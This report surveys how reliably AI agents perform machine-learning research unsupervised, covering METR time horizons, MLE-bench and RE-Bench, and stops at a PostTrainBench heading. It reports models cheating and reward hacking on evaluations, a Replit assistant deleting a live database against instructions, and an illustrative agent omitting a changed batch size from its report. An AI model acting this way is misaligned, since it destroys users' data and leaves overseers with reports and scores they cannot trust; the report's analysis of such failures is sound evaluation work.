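# How reliably AI agents carry out machine-learning research without supervision

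## Agents, research tasks and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, such as a command line, a set of files or a web browser, until it stops or its budget runs out. Companies and academic groups now use agents for machine-learning research, which involves building, training and testing AI systems. The agents write training code, run experiments, read the results and sometimes draft the paper. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of possible uses, from a researcher asking an AI system to suggest hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers carrying out every part of the process. The closer a developer comes to full automation, the more it matters that agents do the work properly when nobody is checking.

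### A small job, step by step

Suppose a researcher has a training script that crashes. She asks an agent to fix it, train the model for one pass through the data, and report the accuracy on test examples the model has not seen.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, lets it act. The scaffold sends the model the researcher's request and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a command, such as one that prints the script. The scaffold runs the command on a computer, adds the output to a running record, and sends the whole record back to the model, which replies with the next command. This command starts the script, which returns an error because someone has renamed the folder containing its data. The model edits the path and the script starts, but the graphics processor (GPU) runs out of memory. The model then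 halves the batch size, the number of examples the script processes at once, and the run finishes. The agent reads an accuracy of 91% from the log, writes three sentences for the researcher and issues no further command, which ends the loop.

This was an autonomous success because nobody stepped in. If the researcher had needed to point out the renamed folder, that would have been an intervention, though some studies would still count the job as done.

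But suppose the three sentences leave out the halved batch size. Batch size can affect how well a model trains. If a colleague got 93% last week at the full batch size, the researcher may blame the wrong thing for the gap, even though the agent finished the job and reported a real number.

Scaffolds for longer work do much more than this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on research questions. Their scaffold, OpenClaw, supplied a Linux machine, a running research log and a view of the money and time remaining. It also let the agent delegate work to subagents, which are further agents with their own instructions. One subagent refereed the finished paper, seeing only the paper and a conference review form. With a scaffold this elaborate, a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. A failure can come from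 either, and a single experiment rarely shows which. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran one of their questions again with a different model in a different scaffold.

### Six phases of research work

Repairing a script is a small part of what researchers do. Three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, attempted to list the rest in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here, because the first task is roughly to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything a researcher does. So the researchers split the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and sorted them into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same phases to classify what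 the company's own coding agents do.

The right-hand column below follows an invented project to test whether removing duplicate documents from the training data improves a small language model.

| Phase | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether duplicates deserve a month of the group's GPUs |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | What counts as a duplicate, and which comparison would show an effect |
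| Build | Code and datasets | A program that removes duplicates, and two versions of the dataset |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Two training runs, and a restart when a machine fails |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work | Whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce between two identical runs |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A write-up that admits what the project did not test |

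The repair job involves Build and Run, with a little Communicate at the end. Those phases include most of research engineering, which is the coding, debugging, training and measuring in a project. An open-ended research task depends more on Decide, Design and Analyse, because the agent must choose what to test and what would count as an answer, with no fixed score to improve.

The two overlap. Chan and colleagues use four stages where Epoch AI has six, and they count writing code as part of designing experiments. They also note that overseeing a large training run takes rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, so Run involves judgement too. Even halving the batch size during a repair was a small design decision. Epoch AI's researchers caution that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which their list of human tasks would miss.

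Two real tasks illustrate the difference. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model's results on question-answering tests. It can repeatedly try changes, check the score, and keep whatever raised it. One of the questions Kirgis and colleagues used is how to detect "distribution shift" in models that work on tables of data, which happens when new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. Answering it requires choosing datasets that would test a detector convincingly, deciding which rival methods the detector must beat, and recognising when an idea has failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot "hill-climb" to such choices, that is, reach them through small improvements in a known score.

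How much of AI research resembles the second task is an open question. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), six of the researchers predicted that systems able to solve the evaluations under discussion could automate a significant part of AI R&D. Two were more sceptical, arguing that real R&D relies on harder and more open-ended tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified metrics. If it depends mostly on improving metrics, engineering benchmarks cover nearly all of the work. If it depends on picking the right question, an agent could saturate every one of those benchmarks and people would still have to do the hardest part.

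### What a score depends on

A program called a verifier can usually grade engineering tasks. It might run a set of tests, measure a trained model's error, or compare predictions with hidden correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues say verifiers make evaluation objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. However, success must be defined by measures fixed in advance.

A verifier also checks only what its author thought of. For the repair job, a crude verifier might check that the script ends without an error, which would pass an agent that deleted the failing lines. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score in a way the task's author did not intend, without doing the work. A stricter verifier would rerun the repaired script and compare the accuracy with the reported figure, but it would still miss the unmentioned batch size. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Rabanser,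 Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

A score also needs a human baseline, which is the result skilled people get on the same task or the time they take. An accuracy of 91% is unimpressive if any competent person gets 95% in an afternoon, but impressive if experts give up at 88%. MLE-Bench draws its tasks from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and uses their leaderboards as its human baseline. RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits. A leaderboard includes many people, but they chose whether to enter and how long to spend. A timed comparison controls for both, usually with far fewer people. Baselines measured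 in hours are also used to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a task's answer is in the model's training data or on the open web, where an agent with a browser can find it. Tasks based on old contests or published papers are exposed to it. It is hard to tell afterwards whether an agent worked out the answer, remembered it or looked it up. Because contamination mostly raises scores, a high score on a contaminated task is weak evidence of skill, but a low score is still good evidence of failure.

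Kirgis and colleagues avoid the problem with a "shadow evaluation", in which the agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade what it produces. This works only until the paper becomes public. One of their two papers already has, so a model trained later may have seen its findings. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest benchmarks that generate fresh variants of their tasks, which also makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers.

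### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at its best. Reliability is what it does each time.

Suppose two invented agents each attempt ten repair jobs like the one above, ten times per job. The steady agent solves the same seven jobs and fails the same three every time. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any job on any attempt, with no pattern to its failures. Both average about 70%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would not show the difference. After a week with the steady agent, the researcher knows which three jobs to do herself and can mostly stop checking the other seven, whereas she has to check everything the erratic agent does.

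The erratic agent scores higher than the steady one on a test of best performance. Given ten tries at each job, it will almost certainly solve all ten jobs at least once, while the steady agent will never solve more than seven. But the erratic agent has only about a one in thirty-five chance of getting a particular job right ten times in a row.

The example covers only consistency, one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues drew from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat the subject. Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out or someone words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success, so that a person knows when to check its work. Safety, in the narrow sense used here,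 is how bad the failures are when they happen. They cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Success rate doesn't measure this severity, because an agent that fails one job in ten by stopping with an error message has the same rate as one that fails one job in ten by destroying data.

Rabanser and colleagues hold that all four are independent of raw capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits. That seems right for agents in the middle of the capability scale, but it matters less near the top, because an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. They also accept that taking the same path every time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. For example, a research group that asks for ten ideas wants them to differ, but it wants ten analyses of the same data to reach the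 same conclusion.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Why the question matters, and what could answer it

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which will then find further improvements. Forecasters often call the result an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues add that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock, though limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow things down. This loop runs fast only if people hand over large pieces of research. Kirgis and colleagues say many of these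 forecasts rely on researchers delegating entire projects and then judging whether the results advance their work. In the faster versions, no person judges the results either, and whether a developer could sensibly allow that depends partly on how reliable agents prove to be. OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision, and that for now people set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

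Chan and colleagues distinguish evaluations, which indicate whether AI could automate a piece of research, from records of how far it has done so in practice. Timed tasks are evaluations, and they can show how long a job an agent is able to finish. Engineering benchmarks with a verifier show whether an agent can improve a known score, and how it compares with people who attempted the same task. Replication tasks test whether an agent can follow a long piece of work through to a result that someone has already obtained. CORE-Bench, for example, asks agents to reproduce published studies from their code and data. All three tend to favour work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI's researchers use the term "streetlighting" for the danger that forecasters extend the trend they can measure, which may not be the one they care about.

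Repeated runs of the same task measure consistency directly, but few benchmarks include them. Expert grading of open-ended work, whether by peer reviewers or by researchers whose paper the agent shadowed, comes closest to testing research judgement, but it takes experts days of reading, so the samples are tiny. Records from inside AI companies cover a great many real jobs, including the complications that benchmarks leave out. However, they come from the companies that sell the agents, and in OpenAI's case an AI classifier decides which jobs succeeded. Careful reading of the logs of what agents did between the request and the report can reveal problems that a success rate would not, such as an agent halving the batch size without saying so.

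## How long a task agents can finish

Researchers can use timed tasks to express an agent's success rate as a length of work, which a research manager can compare with her own projects. The best-known series of these measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the individual steps, and that the time a skilled person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

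A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, and the agent may need only a fraction of that time to finish it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR takes its tasks from RE-Bench, HCAST (a larger set of software tasks that METR built) and a set of short software tasks. Each task has written instructions, a computer to work on and automatic scoring. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault.

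METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as the main fields in its task suite but does not give the share of each. RE-Bench consists entirely of machine-learning research engineering, but its seven problems could make up at most 3% of the current suite of 228 tasks. HCAST also contains some machine-learning tasks. A time horizon is therefore evidence about well-specified technical work in general, and a model that was unusually good or bad at training other models could have much the same horizon as one that was average at it.

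METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single slow attempt. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. When a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

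METR's staff next choose a scaffold for the agent using a small separate group of tasks, and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then launch six independent runs of every task in the main set, roughly a thousand runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like reward hacking, staff flag others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs and decide the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

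The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of t. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

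Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and b measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and it has a 20% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. If b is 2, its 80% horizon is an hour, and its chance on the eight-hour task is about 6%. The 50% horizon is the same in both cases, but a researcher with many one-hour jobs would much prefer the second agent.

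### From minutes to hours

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description or the human time of 53 others, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are five of the models, with release dates added:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
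|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly redrawing tasks and runs from its own data many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals are wide for the newest models, at the bottom of the table, so a difference between two neighbouring models there can easily be noise.

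Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the growth over the whole series. METR calculates that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The measured rate of recent growth depends partly on the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. Changing the suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, but it still considers the new suite an improvement.

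A change of testing software had a smaller effect. METR simultaneously switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, but that difference is well within both confidence intervals.

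On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when the data are thin. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, about 8% below the January figure. That difference is small compared with the model's interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

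By then newer models had moved well past it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in the same file, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

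### Finishing most of the time, and nearly every time

Someone who hands over a job without checking the result needs to know how long a task the agent can finish nearly every time. METR reports an 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes.

Those two points determine the rest of the curve. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is 5.16 times the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so b is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 5.16, or about 0.84. The formula gives 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, on a task 230 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is about four minutes. A two-week job of 80 hours is five times the 50% horizon, and the curve gives Mythos Preview about a 20% chance of finishing it.

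The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. The horizon is then like a radioactive half-life, and the chance of success halves with each additional horizon's length of work. An 80-hour task is five half-lives for Mythos Preview, so its chance of success would be one in 32, or about 3%.

So METR's curve gives a 20% chance of success on the same job, and the half-life model gives 3%. The two agree at 16 hours because the half-life model takes its one parameter from that point. At 80% success, the half-life model predicts a horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, while METR's curve gives 3 hours 6 minutes. The two also differ for earlier models. The table below uses the corrected values for the first three models, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

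| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR's curve | 80% horizon, half-life model | 99% horizon, METR's curve extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1 h 35 min | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1 h 54 min | 81 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3 h 52 min | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 h 06 min | 5 h 09 min | 4 minutes |

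All four models do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. One likely reason is that failure depends heavily on which task the agent gets. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length had the same 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Much of GPT-5's failure therefore seems to have come from lacking skills that particular tasks require, and comparatively little from occasional mistakes over a long series of steps.

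An agent that lacks certain skills will fail some 20-minute tasks every time and finish some very long ones, which is consistent with a shallow curve. The horizon is based only on task length, so it doesn't help a researcher predict which tasks the agent will fail.

The 99% horizons in the last column are extrapolated and should be read with caution. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 99% horizon fell from 81 seconds to 19. The fall probably comes from the curve fit rather than from the newer model becoming less dependable on one-minute tasks. The 80% horizon stayed almost level while the 50% horizon jumped, which flattened the fitted curve and lowered the 99% horizon. The flattening could easily be chance, because the intervals for the 80% horizon are wide (32 to 132 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6).

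The Mythos Preview example is just as sensitive. If the 80% horizon stays at 3 hours 6 minutes and the 50% horizon moves to the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, the chance of finishing the 80-hour job is about 4% and the 99% horizon is about 18 minutes. If the 50% horizon moves to the top, 55 hours, the chance is 45% and the 99% horizon is 14 seconds. The two horizons would tend to move together, so these ranges are too wide, but they show how poorly the data constrain either end of the curve.

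In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He used splines, which are flexible curves made of joined segments, and item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. Difficulty did rise almost in a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes three.

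Mythos Preview's four-minute 99% horizon falls inside that flat stretch. METR's formula gives the model a 95% chance of finishing a 30-minute task and a 99% chance of finishing a four-minute one. If tasks of the two lengths are about equally hard, the model's real success rate should be about the same on both, and its 99% horizon could be nearly half an hour or less than two minutes. Fithian reports that his estimates predict held-out results better than the standard ones, and he recommends reading every horizon alongside diagnostic plots.

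He points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The first gain covers most of the distance between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period was easier to achieve. This can't explain the horizon's growth from 60 minutes to 320 in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling roughly every 113 days, because all of that growth was above the easier range.

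METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says a good measurement would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also badly distort the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred attempts. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to those of the 50% and 80% horizons, which have risen at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now.

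### Running out of long tasks

METR distrusts its figures above 16 hours because its suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. When a model completes most of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time has to be estimated from a curve fitted mostly to shorter tasks, and results on a handful of tasks can shift that estimate a long way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls even the expanded suite nearly saturated.

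The human times for the long tasks are also weakly supported, because METR has measured only five of the 31 and estimated the other 26. Measuring them is slow and expensive, because someone with the right skills has to spend a working day or more on each attempt, and some people will give up.

Failed human attempts are a problem for tasks of every length because METR averages only the successful times. If two people failed to finish a task and a third took two hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual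 difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that stretches all the task lengths by the same proportion shifts every model together without changing the slope. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the slope but that he could not test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the short ones. He has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

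METR cautions that the people it hires to do its tasks have never seen the code before, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An experienced member of a research group might finish the same task much faster, so a model's horizon measured in that person's hours would be shorter.

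Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it accepted their scores. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have done the tasks honestly. Leaving them out reduces the evidence, probably most on tasks that were hard to do honestly, where the model was more likely to cheat. Accepting their scores gives the model credit for a skill the test is not meant to measure.

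The highest of those three figures is about 24 times the lowest. At the 89-day doubling time, that gap equals more than a year of progress, and it depends entirely on a scoring decision. METR does not regard the figures as robust. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the best starting point for anyone who wants to leave research to an agent, because a run that cheats is no use to them, whatever the model might have been capable of. How often agents cheat varies a good deal from one setting to another.

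### Code that passes the tests

A verifier scores every task in the suite, and METR has checked how well that kind of scoring matches people's judgment of the same work. One comparison used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source software projects. The agent changes the code, and the project's tests decide whether the change worked. METR checked whether the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, would accept changes that had passed. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's work, the maintainers rejected half of them, for reasons that included poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

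If the same proportion held for METR's own tasks, only 40% of Mythos Preview's work would be acceptable at 3 hours 6 minutes, the task length at which it passes 80% of the time. No shorter task would raise that to 80%, because even if the agent passed every test, half its work would still be sent back. This calculation is too harsh to use as an estimate. Maintainers also send back code written by people, often for small faults that take minutes to fix, and they have reason to care about style in a project that will last for years, whereas a script that a research group will run once and delete mostly has to give the right answer.

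However, research code can have faults that tests miss and that matter more than style, like the unreported batch size in the earlier repair job. So the half that maintainers rejected is better evidence that work can pass a test without being acceptable than of how often this happens in machine learning.

METR has found the same gap by other means. Its researchers report that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR cites both findings to explain why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. It adds that real jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that the horizon describes what a newcomer could do in eight hours. The tasks also come from a few technical fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting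 from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Some forecasters have drawn stronger conclusions from the chart than METR does. Naam disputes those conclusions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google that he says show far shorter horizons than the benchmark and slower growth. OpenAI, for example, estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, 2026). On METR's curve, Mythos Preview, an earlier model from another company, had a success rate above 80% on two-hour tasks and not far below 80% on four-hour tasks.

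Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and those tend to be tidier than real work. He adds that the people who make the charts did their best before any real-world data existed. His explanation fits METR's own findings about messy tasks and probably accounts for much of the gap.

METR's hours are for people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who know their systems well, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take a day or more on METR's scale, which would explain some of the gap between the two results without either measurement being wrong. The two agents may also have received different instructions, since METR writes its tasks to be complete and unambiguous and a busy researcher does not. Research groups that delegate work to an agent will write instructions like the busy researcher's, so this difference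 would make the benchmark a less useful guide for them.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with a new evaluation suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

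The trend has continued on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This roughly matches a projection from older figures. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and doubling that every 3.6 months gives around 46 hours by early September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The match is partly luck, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 60 hours.

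METR also had almost no measured human times at the beginning of the year for tasks as long as a 40-hour working week. For tasks that long, suite builders must rely more on estimates, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shows how much a systematic error in human times could affect the results.

The open-ended tasks gave a very different result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

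AI research groups routinely design evaluations. Someone has to decide what is worth measuring, what would count as a good result, and how a model might get a high score without deserving it. An agent can write the code for an evaluation in minutes and still have chosen a question nobody needs answered. METR's staff build evaluations for a living and are demanding judges, so a design that falls short of their standard might have satisfied someone else. Even so, it is odd that agents fail completely at this when they can finish checkable tasks that take a person a working week.

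MIT Technology Review, as reported by Newsroom America, attributes this to how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to show, as when choosing a new research direction. If that is right, the length of checkable tasks that models can finish could keep doubling for some time without the models getting much better at choosing what to work on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whose group has tested agents on open-ended research, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

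## Machine-learning engineering tasks scored by a program

Several benchmarks consist only of machine-learning tasks with a checkable result, so they are closer than METR's mixed suite to the work a research group would give an agent. Their weak point is usually the human comparison, which varies by benchmark and can be an old contest leaderboard, an expert working under a time limit, a company's finished model or a method from a published paper. An agent that beats one of these could still fall well short of another.

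### MLE-bench: old Kaggle contests

In a typical Kaggle contest, the organisers publish data and a question, such as how quickly an mRNA vaccine breaks down, and entrants submit predictions. The site ranks the predictions by accuracy on hidden data and gives medals to the best entrants. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished contests into tasks for agents.

The agent receives the contest's description and data and has up to 24 hours on a computer with one GPU. It must submit a file of predictions from a model it has built, and may not fill in the answers from its own knowledge. It can use a server to check the file's format, but the server doesn't reveal the score. A program then works out where the predictions would have ranked on the original leaderboard. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% win at least a bronze medal, while in one with fewer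 than 250 teams, the top 40% do. The main result is the share of attempts that win a medal of any colour. A score of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in as many Kaggle contests as the benchmark includes.

The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median entrant in 29.4%. Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of its attempts in AIDE, 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB. In OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, the agent often stopped early, sometimes after a few minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting it to improve its score until time ran out. The agents also managed their computers badly. Some ran out of memory and crashed, and GPT-4o did little better with a second GPU, which it apparently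 never tried to use.

When o1-preview had eight attempts at each contest, it won a medal at least once in 34.1% of them, about double the 16.9% it achieved with one attempt. If every attempt at every contest had the same 16.9% chance, eight attempts would win a medal in about 77% of contests, so most of the failures must have come from contests that o1-preview was unlikely to win however often it tried. The 34.1% also depends on a grader that has the hidden answers and can identify the winning attempt. A real entrant would have to choose one of the eight without knowing their scores, and AIDE sometimes chose badly. When GPT-4o had 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but at some points in the run it lost medals because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

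Later systems did much better. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which systems with more advanced scaffolds won medals in up to 47% of the contests. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports a system that beat all the others in its comparison on every measure in the benchmark, and suggests that it can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on some complex tasks. The leaderboards can't really support the comparison with humans, because many of the contests are years old and an agent has better tools and methods than the original entrants had. Kaggle also often keeps its hidden test data private, so the benchmark's designers had to build new test sets from the public data. They checked that typical submissions scored about the same on the new and original test sets, but a medal in MLE-bench is still an estimate of what would have happened in the contest.

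Contamination is harder to rule out for the newer systems. In 2024 the designers found that GPT-4o did no better on contests whose web pages it seemed to remember, and that its medal rate barely changed when they rewrote the descriptions to hide their origin (8.4% compared with 8.5%). These results are good evidence that contamination didn't inflate GPT-4o's scores, but they don't cover later models, which may have been trained on more discussion of the same 75 contests.

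### RE-Bench: experts and agents against the clock

RE-Bench compares agents with people more directly, by giving agents and human experts the same timed problems. Wijk and colleagues at METR published the benchmark in 2024. Its seven problems include making GPU code run faster and improving a small model's answers to questions. Each agent or expert starts with a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve it, and a program measures the improvement.

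With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents led early because they could write and test code far faster than a person and already knew the standard techniques. An expert spends much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and waiting for a first result. After that, the experts gained more from extra time than the agents did. A person who has seen three experiments fail usually has some idea why and can design a better fourth one. The agents of 2024 tended to keep an early wrong assumption or try small variations on the same idea, so their scores levelled off.

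Newer models would probably overtake the experts at eight hours. The leading agents' 50% horizon has since grown well beyond eight hours, and an agent with a horizon that long must make some use of what it learned earlier in the task. But finishing a task that took a person eight hours is different from beating an expert's best result after eight hours. METR has also caught newer models cheating on RE-Bench, so their raw scores are unreliable. A fair test now would need new human attempts, and the experts would presumably want to use AI tools.

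### PostTrainBench: training a model in ten hours

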